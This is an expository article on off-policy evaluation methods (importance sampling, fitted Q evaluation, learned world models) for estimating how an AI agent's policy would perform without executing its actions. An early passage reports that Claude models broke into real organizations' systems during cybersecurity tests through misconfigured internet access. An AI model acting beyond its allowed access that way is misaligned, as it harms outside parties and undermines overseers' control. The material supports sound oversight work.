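# Off-policy evaluation for judging AI actions without executing them

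## What off-policy evaluation estimates, and from what

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that estimate how well one way of making decisions would work, using only records of what happened under a different way. A hospital's records can help evaluate a treatment rule that no doctor there follows, and a streaming service can compare two recommendation systems on last month's clicks before any user sees either. The methods matter most where trying a new rule would be expensive, risky or unethical. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) describes two research communities that work on the problem, often without knowing each other's results. Statisticians came to it through the medical question of which patients should get which treatment, and computer scientists came to it through reinforcement learning, the study of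 systems that learn from rewards to choose sequences of actions.

This problem is especially serious for anyone who oversees an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages and the like. Executing an action the agent proposes would reveal the outcome, but nobody can restore a database that had no backup or recall a leaked password. A test environment reduces the risk but does not remove it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests because a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, support evaluating agents built on large language models (LLMs) from existing records because a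 live run costs money and may have irreversible side effects.

### A running example

Suppose an agent handles support tickets for a software company. For each ticket, it can either ask a human (action A) or apply the fix itself (action B). Over 1,000 tickets, it chose between them at random, with the same probabilities whatever the ticket contained.

| Action | Probability | Tickets | Successes | Success rate |
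|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask a human | 0.9 | 900 | 720 | 0.80 |
| B: apply the fix itself | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Both | | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 |

The company is now considering a bolder version of the agent, which would choose B with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. It would like to know how often that version would succeed before letting it near a customer. (The numbers are invented.)

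### Policies, trajectories and value

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The log records the past actions of the logging policy, μ, and their outcomes. The target policy, π, is the one to judge without running it. Some papers call these the behavior policy and the evaluation policy. We write π(a | x) for the probability that π takes action a in situation x, and use the same notation for μ. For the tickets, μ(B) = 0.1 and π(B) = 0.8.

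Each record in the log holds a situation, the action that the logging policy μ took, and an outcome, a number scoring what followed. Here the outcome is 1 for a solved ticket and 0 for an unsolved one. A good log also holds the propensity, the probability that μ would choose the action it took. The propensity is 0.9 for tickets that went to a human and 0.1 for tickets that the agent fixed itself.

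The quantity to estimate is the value of the target policy, the average outcome it would produce if it ran. Let Y(a) stand for the outcome that action a would bring about. Then

V(π) = E[Y(A)], with X drawn from the incoming situations and A drawn from π(· | X),

where E means the average over all that chance can vary, and the capital A in the brackets is whichever action the policy happens to draw. Written out for a finite set of actions, this is

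V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · E[Y(a) | X] ].

To calculate a policy's value, we weight the average outcome of each action in a situation by how often the policy would choose that action there, add up the results, and then average over situations. The logging policy ran, so its average outcome of 0.81 estimates its value, V(μ), directly.

A ticket in the example takes one action. Most work that people give to agents takes many, and each action changes what the agent sees next. Liu and colleagues use WebShop, a simulated online store, to illustrate: the agent reads a web page and its task, writes a text action such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button, receives the next page, and continues. One complete sequence of situations, actions and outcomes is a trajectory,

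τ = (x₁, a₁, y₁, …, x_T, a_T, y_T),

and the number of actions in it, T, is the horizon. The value is then the average total outcome over the trajectories that π would generate:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ yₜ ], with t running from 1 to T.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less; setting it to 1 gives a plain sum. The formula still averages *potential* outcomes, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes explicit, but the outcome at step t now depends on the whole sequence of actions up to t. For example, a purchase at step nine may succeed only because of a search at step two.

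### The outcomes that the log lacks

Nobody saw what the agent's own fix would have done for the 900 tickets that went to a human, or what a human would have done for the other 100. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces this gap with Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed him depends on whether he would have lived without it, which no record can show. Each case has several potential outcomes, one per available action, and the log contains only the outcome of the action taken.

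The gaps in the log are uneven because they depend on which actions the logging policy μ chose. Since μ favoured A, the log has nine records of A for every record of B, while the proposed agent would choose B much more often than A. Averaging the logged outcomes therefore estimates the value of μ rather than that of the proposed agent.

### When an estimate is licensed

Analysts can fill the gaps with averages from other records if three conditions hold. Uehara and colleagues state these conditions formally, and most of the literature uses some version of them under various names.

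*Consistency* requires the logged outcome to equal the potential outcome of the logged action, so Y = Y(a) whenever the action was a. This condition fails when one label covers several different actions. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a patient, Zeus, who would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, so "the outcome of a transplant" has no definite meaning. The condition also fails when cases interfere with each other, as when a fix for one customer restarts a server that another customer's ticket depends on.

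The *no confounding* condition requires that, among cases with the same recorded situation, the choice of action be independent of the potential outcomes. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router, a program that assigns each user's query to one of several language models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model's average in the log may look worse even though the model is better. If the log records each query's difficulty, an analyst can compare the models on equally hard queries. That kind of comparison isn't possible when the log omits the relevant fact, as with the doctor in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) who chooses treatments partly on clinical intuition that isn't recorded in the chart. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design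 for Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that a designer who sets the probabilities of the logged actions satisfies the condition by construction. The ticket agent also satisfies it, because it chose at random.

The *support* condition requires the logging policy μ to have had a positive chance of taking every action that the target policy π might take: μ(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0. If an agent always asked a human before deleting a customer's files, its log contains no evidence about what would happen if it deleted them without asking. The logging policy need not have tried actions that π would never take.

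Under consistency and no confounding, the average logged outcome among cases with situation x and action a equals E[Y(a) | X = x], the average outcome that action a would have produced in *all* cases with situation x, including those where μ chose another action (*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, 2026). Support ensures that this average exists for each action π might take. Together, the three assumptions make the value of a policy that never ran depend only on the distribution of the log, and statisticians then call the value identified. For trajectories, the no-confounding condition has to hold at every step, given the full history before that step, which is a demanding assumption when the trajectory is long.

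### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Identification concerns what an unlimited log could reveal. A real log is finite, so an estimate V̂ will miss the true value V, and it can miss in two ways. Bias is the error that remains on average, over all the logs that chance might have produced: E[V̂] − V. Variance is the average squared distance of V̂ from its own mean, and it measures how much the answer would move from one such log to another. The usual overall measure, mean squared error, combines them:

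E[(V̂ − V)²] = bias² + variance.

More data normally reduces variance but does not necessarily reduce bias. Frauen and colleagues describe an evaluation that uses a language model as judge, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. The judge is biased towards long answers, so grading more answers makes the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

The ticket log has a mild variance problem. The success rate of B rests on 100 tickets, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for A. The proposed agent would use B on four tickets in five, so the less certain rate matters more. The problem becomes serious with thousands of possible actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 items to recommend and a target policy that spread its choices over the ten best. They compared a log of uniformly random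 recommendations with a log of recommendations drawn only from the ten items that looked best in noisy advance estimates. A thousand records from the second log gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from the first.

An estimate can have a low mean squared error even when the log contains no information about the target policy. Douglas and colleagues describe an extreme case, a log with no action that the target policy would ever choose. The standard reweighting estimator then always returns zero, so it has no variance, and in small samples its mean squared error can be lower than that of an unbiased but noisy estimate.

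### Three questions that are easy to confuse

For the ticket agent, "How good would this be?" can mean at least three things. The policy question is what share of tickets the bolder agent would solve, which is V(π). The contrast question is whether the bolder agent would solve a larger share than the present one, and by how much, which is V(π) − V(μ). The single-action question is what will happen if ticket 1,001 arrives, the agent proposes to apply its own fix, and someone lets it.

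Companies mostly want the contrast. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, observe that a firm deciding whether to release a recommendation system cares about the gain over the system now in production, and that this gain is often easier to estimate than either value alone. For two estimates from the same log, V̂(π) for the new policy and V̂(ρ) for the production policy,

Var(V̂(π) − V̂(ρ)) = Var(V̂(π)) + Var(V̂(ρ)) − 2·Cov(V̂(π), V̂(ρ)).

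The last term is twice the covariance of the two estimates, which measures how much they err together. If the log contains many easy cases, both estimates come out too high, and subtraction cancels much of the shared error. The difference has less variance than V̂(π) alone whenever Var(V̂(ρ)) is smaller than twice the covariance. Estimating the difference therefore helps more when the two policies are similar, and helps little when the new policy behaves quite unlike the old one. In the paper's simulations, repeated 1,000 times, estimating the difference directly detected real gaps more often than checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlapped.

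Even a good contrast estimate may not predict what happens after release. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, used data from completed randomized experiments to rank policies that keep learning while they run. They treat the rankings as a way to screen candidates, not as a guarantee, partly because the estimates assume a fixed rule and these policies change their rules as they learn.

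The single-action question is much harder, and no refinement of the average fully answers it. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with a table of Zeus's extended family that stipulates both potential outcomes for all 20 members. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20, killing six and saving six. A real study records only one outcome per person. Its data can often be used to estimate the two averages, but can't be used to identify which people the transplant would kill and which it would save.

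The tickets have the same gap. Even if the success rates of 0.80 and 0.90 are exact, the share of tickets on which the agent's fix would fail and a human would have succeeded could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. More tickets would not narrow that range, because each ticket gets only one treatment. An analyst can restrict the average to past tickets that resemble number 1,001, which helps to the extent that the log records what makes this ticket unusual, but the result is still a success rate among similar tickets.

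An average outcome is least useful to an overseer when harm is rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, about one in 23,500. Those six runs would barely have changed the average outcome over all the runs, and that average would have been little help to someone deciding whether to allow the next command in one of them.

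## Reweighting logged outcomes with importance sampling

The ticket log has the right kind of evidence about the bolder agent, but too few of its records are of B. Importance sampling corrects this imbalance by weighting some records more than others. It requires only each policy's action probabilities, not a theory of why tickets succeed or fail.

### The change of measure

Write q(x, a) for E[Y(a) | X = x], so that V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · q(X, a) ]. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a | X) leaves the sum unchanged:

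V(π) = E[ Σₐ μ(a | X) · (π(a | X) / μ(a | X)) · q(X, a) ] = E_μ[ w·Y ], with w = π(A | X) / μ(A | X).

The actions now carry the logging policy's probabilities, so the expression is an average over the kind of record that μ produces, which is what E_μ means. The ratio w is the importance weight. Replacing the average over all possible records with the average over the n records in the log gives the estimator:

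V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ.

Each term wᵢYᵢ has mean V(π), so their average is an unbiased estimate of V(π) for a log of any size. The argument uses every condition from the previous section. Consistency and no confounding let logged outcomes stand in for q, and support rules out division by zero. If μ never takes some action that π would take, that action's term drops out of the sum and, when outcomes can't be negative, the estimate is too low on average. The argument also needs the exact propensities.

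For the tickets, the weight of A is 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 and the weight of B is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The 720 successes under A count as 160, the 90 successes under B count as 720, and the estimate is

(160 + 720) / 1,000 = 0.88.

The idea came from survey sampling, where a sampled household that had a one-in-ten chance of selection should represent ten households. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) proposed estimating a population total by dividing each sampled value by its probability of selection and summing the results. Off-policy evaluation uses this method under the name inverse propensity scoring (IPS). Precup, Sutton and Singh brought it into reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). They knew of only one earlier method in that field that handled sequences of actions properly.

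### A few records carry most of the estimate

Each B ticket counts 36 times as much as an A ticket. One more success under B would raise the estimate by 0.8 percentage points, while one more under A would raise it by 0.02. The 100 B tickets are a tenth of the log but contribute 82 percent of the estimate.

The effective sample size puts a number on this concentration:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

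The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are equal. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so n_eff = 1,000,000 / 6,444 ≈ 155. The log of 1,000 tickets is roughly as informative as 155 tickets handled by the bolder agent itself. The formula uses only the weights, and a high n_eff can mislead, particularly when actions are free text.

The variance of the estimate is

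Var(V̂) = (1/n) · ( E_μ[w²Y²] − V(π)² ).

For outcomes of 0 or 1, the first term in the brackets equals E[ Σₐ (π(a | X)² / μ(a | X)) · q(X, a) ]. Because the propensity is in the denominator, an action that μ rarely takes and π often takes can dominate the sum. In the example, B contributes 5.76 to this term and A contributes 0.04. The standard error is 7.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.0 that running the bolder agent on 1,000 tickets would give. Owen's lecture *Monte Carlo* (2018) warns that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also give infinite variance.

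The same formula shows what a good log would contain. Douglas and colleagues prove that, for outcomes of 0 or 1, the best unbiased design logs each action in proportion to π(a | x)·√q(x, a). In one of their examples, the target policy takes one action 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. In the best log, the first action makes up 25 percent of the records. Such a log can estimate the target policy's value more precisely than running the target policy would, because it contains more records where the outcome matters most. However, the designer has to know the success rates at least roughly beforehand.

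### Self-normalized weights

The standard error of 7.1 points is much larger than the roughly 2.6 points that 155 ordinary tickets, the effective sample size, would give. Most of the excess comes from chance variation in how often the agent picked B. If the same agent had picked B on 120 tickets, with the same success rates, the estimate would be (156 + 864) / 1,000 = 1.02, a success rate above 100 percent. About one log in fifty would have at least that many B choices.

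The weights themselves reveal the problem. As *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) notes, they should average 1 in expectation, and in the log with 120 B tickets they average 1.16. Self-normalization divides by their actual sum instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

On the unlucky log it gives 0.883, and its standard error is about 2.4 points instead of 7.1. The estimate always falls within the range of the logged outcomes because it is a weighted average of them.

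Self-normalization introduces some bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimator returns the logged outcome, so on average it estimates V(μ) rather than V(π). The bias shrinks as the log grows, and most practitioners accept it. In the simulations of *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalization lowered the error in some settings where the ratios were very high, made little difference in others, and occasionally increased it slightly.

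Self-normalization matters more when someone uses the estimates to search for a good policy. If a solved ticket scores 0 and an unsolved one scores −1, a policy that avoids every action in the log gets a plain estimate of 0, the best possible score, without any evidence. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this problem propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. The self-normalized estimate is undefined for such a policy because its weights sum to zero.

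Subtracting a constant β from the outcomes achieves much the same without the bias, provided the analyst fixes β in advance or fits it on separate records:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(Yᵢ − β).

In large logs, self-normalization has the same variance as this estimator with β = V(π). That value is usually close to the best β but not equal to it, so the best β does at least as well as self-normalization. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) takes its title from this comparison. For the tickets, the difference is negligible.

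### Clipping

A blunter repair caps every weight at some limit c:

V̂_clip = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, c)·Yᵢ.

The cap limits how much any one record can change the estimate, and it lowers the estimate by E_μ[max(w − c, 0)·Y] on average. With c = 4, the standard error for the tickets falls from 7.1 points to 3.5, but the estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.52. The added bias far outweighs the reduction in standard error because the capped action is the one the bolder agent would take most of the time. Clipping makes more sense when the actions with the largest weights contribute little to the target policy's value.

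Dividing by the sum of the capped weights removes most of the error caused by the cap and gives 0.867, which is exactly the success rate of an agent that chooses B two times in three. In effect, the cap has replaced the proposed agent with one closer to the logging policy, so the company would get a fairly precise estimate of the wrong agent's success rate.

Leaving an action out of the log altogether trades bias for variance in the same way. Douglas and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an action to be worth logging. For outcomes of 0 or 1, including it lowers the mean squared error of the plain estimate if

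μ(a | x) > 1 / ( q(x, a)·(n·Pr(x) + 1) ),

where Pr(x) is how often situation x arises. With 1,000 interchangeable tickets and a success rate of 0.9, any propensity above about 0.0011 is enough. The threshold is much higher for a situation that arises once in a thousand cases.

### Logs from several policies

A company that often updates its agent will have logs from several versions. Suppose the support company also had 1,000 tickets from a version that chose B half the time. The obvious approach weights each record according to the version that produced it, so a B ticket counts 8 in the first log and 1.6 in the second. Both logs give unbiased estimates, but noise from the first can dominate the combined estimate.

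*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which discarding data lowers the variance of the importance sampling estimate. The example has two records, one from each of two logging policies. The better action has a reward of 10 and the worse one has a reward of 1. The target policy picks the better action with probability 0.8, the first logging policy with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9. The estimate has a variance of 64.27 with both records and 4.27 without the record from the first policy.

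They propose two better ways to combine the logs. *Balanced* weighting treats the pooled log as the work of one average policy, μ̄(a | x), in which each version counts in proportion to its number of records:

V̂_bal = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ · π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / μ̄(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

For the tickets, μ̄(B) = 0.3, so every B ticket gets a weight of 2.67, whichever version handled it. The estimate remains unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the obvious approach. Balanced weighting also relaxes the support condition, because an action needs a positive probability under at least one version, not all of them. However, it requires the probability that *every* version would have given to each logged action, so the company has to keep its old agents usable for computing these probabilities.

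The other proposal, *weighted* IPS, keeps each version's own weights but makes each log's influence inversely proportional to the variance of w·Y in that log. In the two-record example, weighted IPS has a variance of 4.19, compared with 12.43 for balanced weighting, but this ranking isn't general. In experiments on three classification datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that weighted IPS did better than balanced weighting when the logging policies differed greatly and worse when they were similar.

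Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, remove the need to choose between them. They minimize the variance over a whole class of unbiased weightings that contains the three estimators above. For K logging policies μ₁, …, μ_K, the solution is balanced weighting with a correction:

V̂_opt = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ·π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)/μ̄(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) − Σₖ αₖ·( μₖ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)/μ̄(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) − 1 ) ].

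Across the pooled log, each ratio μₖ/μ̄ has expectation 1, so the correction has mean zero and adds no bias. It works like the constant β above, in that it varies with which actions happen to be logged, and subtracting it cancels part of the noise. The coefficients αₖ solve a system of K linear equations whose entries are averages from the log. Fitting them on one part of the log and applying them to another keeps the estimate unbiased. With only one logging policy, the ratio is always 1 and the correction disappears.

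Huh and Seo tested the new estimator on four classification datasets that they turned into decision problems, with labels as actions and an outcome of 1 for a correct label. On OptDigits, with two logs of equal size, the standard deviation of the estimate over 200 trials was 0.026 for the obvious approach, 0.009 for balanced weighting, 0.008 for weighted IPS and 0.005 for the new estimator. Across all settings, the new estimator had a lower error than the older three in all 276 comparisons. The tests suited it well because every logging policy was a mixture of the target policy and random choice. Combinations of the logging policies could therefore reproduce the target policy, which is close to the ideal condition for the correction. The improvement may be smaller with logs from unrelated versions of an agent. The guarantee of lowest variance holds only for large logs and single decisions.

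### When nobody recorded the propensities

Many logs lack propensities, so the analyst has to estimate them from the actions. Surprisingly, this can make the result more accurate. In the log with 120 B tickets, the observed frequencies give propensities of 0.12 and 0.88 rather than the true 0.1 and 0.9, which corrects for the chance surplus of B tickets. The weights become 6.67 and 0.227, and the estimate is exactly 0.88, compared with 1.02 using the true propensities.

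It works so neatly only because the agent ignored what the tickets contained. When propensities vary with the situation, the analyst has to fit a model of them, μ̂, and each action's contribution to the estimate is off by a factor of μ/μ̂. More data doesn't fix this if the model has the wrong form. An error of a given size matters most when the propensity is small. If the model puts the propensity of B at 0.05 instead of 0.1, B's weight doubles and its contribution rises from 0.72 to 1.44. An error of the same size for A, 0.95 instead of 0.9, lowers A's contribution only from 0.16 to 0.152.

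Huh and Seo repeated their experiments with fitted propensities. They mixed a little uniform randomness into each fitted policy and raised every propensity below 0.001 to that level, which in effect clips the importance weights. Their estimator still beat the older three in 262 of 276 comparisons. Weighted IPS sometimes did worse than balanced weighting because it relies on estimated variances, which propensity errors distort. Their guarantee of lowest variance does not hold in general with fitted propensities, since propensity errors add to the error of the estimate even in large logs. Anyone who controls the logging policy can avoid these errors by storing the probabilities when the agent acts.

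### Sequences of actions

The same derivation works for a whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each outcome and next situation. The environment responds in the same way whichever policy acts, so its factors cancel in the ratio:

w₁:T = Πₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) / μ(aₜ | xₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

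Here xₜ includes everything the policy uses to choose an action, such as the earlier steps of the task. The estimator multiplies each trajectory's total outcome by this product and averages the results over the n logged trajectories. The analyst doesn't need to know how the environment works.

Suppose the ticket agent makes three choices in a row, with the same probabilities as before, and a customer scores the first one immediately. If the agent chose B each time, the product is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If it chose B and then A twice, the product is about 0.4. The first score is therefore multiplied by either 512 or about 0.4, depending on later choices that could not have affected it.

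Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues introduced, removes these irrelevant factors. It weights each outcome only by the ratios up to that point:

V̂_PD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · w₁:t · yₜ, with w₁:t and yₜ taken from trajectory i.

The customer's first score then has a weight of 8 in both cases. The estimate remains unbiased because the product of the later ratios averages 1, given everything up to step t, so dropping that product doesn't change the expected value of any term.

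An agent often gets its only score at the end, when a purchase goes through or a test passes. Every action then comes before the score, so per-decision weighting drops none of the ratios and gives the same estimate as weighting the whole trajectory. Both use the full product of ratios, whose spread grows with the number of steps.

Per-decision weighting is not always an improvement, even when there are outcomes at every step. Precup and colleagues compared the methods on 100 randomly generated environments, each with 100 situations and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80 percent of the time. Per-decision weighting was fairly efficient in the long run when the logging policy chose both actions equally often, but it learned slowly when the logging policy reversed the target's preferences. Plain trajectory weighting was slow and noisy, and self-normalizing it helped a great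 deal. Self-normalizing the per-decision version gave fairly poor results under both logging policies, which surprised the researchers. Tree backup, which uses learned estimates of each action's value and needs no propensities, performed best over medium and long runs.

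## Predicting outcomes with value functions and learned environment models

An analyst can fit a model that predicts outcomes and average its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. This avoids the large weights that can arise when reweighting logged outcomes, but the estimate is only as good as the predictions.

### The direct method

The analyst first fits an outcome model, q̂(x, a), which predicts the outcome from the situation and the action. Any regression method will do. The direct method then averages the predictions over the logged situations, using the target policy's probabilities:

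V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) · q̂(Xᵢ, a).

The logged outcomes affect the estimate only through the fitted model, and the propensities don't appear at all.

For the tickets, the simplest outcome model is the logged success rate of each action. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.88, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for plain importance sampling. When the outcome model is a table of averages, the direct method gives the same answer as importance sampling with propensities fitted from the same table.

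Real tickets differ in too many ways for a table, so the model has to generalize from some tickets to others, and it can do this badly. Suppose it's right about A, at 0.8, but rates B at 0.7 instead of 0.9. The estimate becomes

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.72.

The company would conclude that the bolder agent is worse than the current one, which solves 81 percent of tickets, when it's actually better. The estimate's bias is Σₐ π(a)·(q̂(a) − q(a)) = 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16.

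An analyst could not detect the error from the estimate itself. This model makes the same prediction for every ticket, so a standard error computed from the spread of its predictions would be zero. The model's overall fit to the log hardly reveals the error either. Its mean squared prediction error is 0.157, compared with 0.153 for a perfect model, which would still have some error because outcomes are partly random. The difference is small because B makes up only a tenth of the log, but the bolder agent chooses B four fifths of the time. Checking the B tickets separately would show that the predictions are 0.2 too low on average. Doubly robust estimators use such errors to correct the estimate.

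### Fitted Q evaluation

When a task takes many steps, the model has to predict the total outcome of everything that follows an action. Write Q^π(x, a) for the average total outcome of taking action a in situation x and following the target policy π from then on. An analyst can't fit this by regression on the logged totals, because they show what happened when the logging policy μ carried on, not π. However, Q^π satisfies the Bellman equation, which links each step to the next:

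Q^π(x, a) = E[ Y + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | X′) · Q^π(X′, a′) | x, a ],

where X′ is the next situation. Given x and a, the immediate outcome Y and the next situation X′ don't depend on which policy chose the action, so logged steps are valid evidence about both.

Fitted Q evaluation turns this equation into a series of ordinary regressions. Le, Voloshin and Yue introduced it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019). They wanted to use recorded behavior to learn policies that met constraints, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane. To check whether a new policy met the constraints, they had to evaluate it from the same records.

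The inputs are the log, split into single steps (xᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ, x′ᵢ), the target policy π, and a class F of candidate functions, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary function Q₀ in F and repeats two operations for k = 1, …, K:

1. For every logged step, compute zᵢ = yᵢ + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | x′ᵢ) · Qₖ₋₁(x′ᵢ, a′), the logged outcome plus the predicted value of what π would do next. If the task ended at that step, zᵢ is just yᵢ.
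2. Choose Qₖ as the function f in F that minimizes Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − zᵢ)².

The output is the average of Σₐ π(a | x) · Q_K(x, a) over the starting situations.

Suppose a task has three steps, the only score comes at the end, and Q₀ is zero everywhere. The first round of fitting trains Q to predict the score from the last step. The second round extends the prediction to the middle step, and the third to the first step. No round divides one policy's probability by another's, so there are no importance weights that could become extremely large.

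In exchange, the method needs two strong assumptions. The first is coverage, which means the log must contain enough examples of the situations π would reach and the actions it would take in them. The second is Bellman completeness, which means F must be closed under the Bellman update. For any function f in F, the function that the update would produce from f with unlimited data must also be in F. F can contain the correct function, Q^π, and still fail this condition. Adding functions to F can break the condition, because F must then contain their updates too.

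Repeated regression can move predictions away from the correct values even when the model can represent those values exactly. In a task with two situations, the first always leads to the second, and then the task ends. There is only one action and every outcome is zero, so the correct value is zero in both situations. The model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for the first situation and 2θ for the second, so its predictions are correct when θ = 0. If the log contains only steps from the first situation, each round of regression replaces θ with γ · 2θ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, θ grows by a factor of 1.8 per round and reaches 357 times its starting value after ten rounds.

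Better coverage can prevent this. If the data has equally many records from both situations, each round multiplies θ by 0.36, and the estimate converges to the right answer. If it has one record from the second situation for every ten from the first, the factor is 1.29, and the estimate still diverges.

The target policy visits both situations equally often, so one remedy is to make them equally frequent in the log by reweighting it. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) does this with an occupancy ratio, which measures how much more often the target policy reaches a given situation and action than the logging policy does. One term in the paper's error bound is the product of the error from the class not being closed and the error in the weights. With exact weights that term is zero, leaving only sampling error and the error from F not containing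 Q^π. But the analyst has to estimate the weights, which is itself difficult.

Even when fitted Q evaluation converges, its estimate may be badly wrong. If π would take an action a′ in situation x′ but the log has no example of it there, Qₖ₋₁(x′, a′) is an extrapolation that no record can correct. The next round uses this value as data, which carries any error back to earlier situations.

### Running the policy inside a learned model

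Model-based evaluation learns how the environment responds to actions, then runs the target policy π in the learned environment. It uses the log to fit a distribution over next situations, P̂(x′ | x, a), and a predicted outcome, R̂(x, a). A rollout takes a starting situation from the log, then repeatedly draws an action from π and the next situation from P̂ until the task ends. The estimate is the average total predicted outcome over many rollouts.

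Learned environment models are attractive for judging an AI agent because the agent writes real commands but nobody executes them. The rollouts also leave a record that a person can inspect, at least when the model produces readable text or video. The same model can be used to evaluate many candidate policies.

The main weakness of learned environment models is that their errors compound. Suppose that at each step the model has a 1 percent chance of predicting a next situation that would not have occurred in the real environment. The chance that a rollout contains no such error is 90 percent after 10 steps, 74 percent after 30, and 37 percent after 100. If the error rate is ε per step, the rollout lasts T steps, and each step's outcome lies between 0 and 1, the estimated total can be off by up to about εT²/2, because one early mistake can make every later outcome wrong. Doubling T therefore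 quadruples the worst-case error. In practice, errors may partly cancel, and in some tasks an early mistake has little effect on later outcomes.

Measuring ε is also a problem. It has to be small in the situations the *target* policy reaches, but an analyst can only test the model on situations the *logging* policy reached.

### Stitching short segments together

One way to reduce compounding errors is to predict several steps at once. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of generative model that turns random noise into realistic examples by gradually removing the noise. The model generates a trajectory in segments of situations and actions, starting each segment from the last situation of the previous one. Segments of eight steps worked best in the paper's tests. A separate neural network predicts the outcomes.

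A model trained on the log would normally imitate the logging policy. To make it imitate the target policy instead, STITCH-OPE adjusts each segment during denoising in the direction

α · ∇ Σₜ log π(aₜ | xₜ) − λ · ∇ Σₜ log μ(aₜ | xₜ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the segment. This favors actions that are more probable under π than under μ. With α = λ = 1, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the importance weight, so the method builds the same correction into the generator instead of applying it to logged outcomes. In practice, the full correction can push the segments so far from the data that they become physically impossible, and the researchers found that λ should be positive but smaller than α.

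The researchers tested STITCH-OPE on three simulated walking or running robots and two classic control problems, with ten target policies for each robot. They ran every policy in the simulator to get its true value. By their count, STITCH-OPE did best in 11 of 15 comparisons, which covered three measures of accuracy in each of the five environments. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 for STITCH-OPE and from −0.03 to 0.89 for fitted Q evaluation.

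They also varied the horizon for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This table gives the logarithm of each method's root mean squared error, so lower numbers are better.

| Horizon | Fitted Q evaluation | Importance sampling | One-step model | Whole-trajectory diffusion | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −2.23 | −3.82 | −3.66 | −3.65 | −4.34 |
| 256 | −1.36 | −2.04 | −2.98 | −3.03 | −3.19 |
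| 512 | −0.99 | −1.19 | −2.17 | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| 1,000 | −0.69 | −0.81 | −1.24 | −1.45 | −1.61 |

Every method gets worse as the horizon grows, partly because longer tasks have larger totals and the table puts all horizons on one scale. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative. Importance sampling is second best at 128 steps and second worst at 1,000. The one-step model holds up better, despite its compounding errors, and STITCH-OPE is the best at every horizon.

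Goli and colleagues caution that their method may generate impossible trajectories and biased estimates if the target policy often takes actions that the logging policy never took. They also leave open whether the advantage carries over to problems outside robotics.

### A simulated environment for language agents

STITCH-OPE can generate situations and actions together because a robot's situations and actions are both lists of numbers. This doesn't work for an LLM agent, which writes its action as text, and only after reading the latest page or command output. Liu and colleagues therefore built ADWM (Autoregressive Diffusion World Model), in which a diffusion model and the agent take turns.

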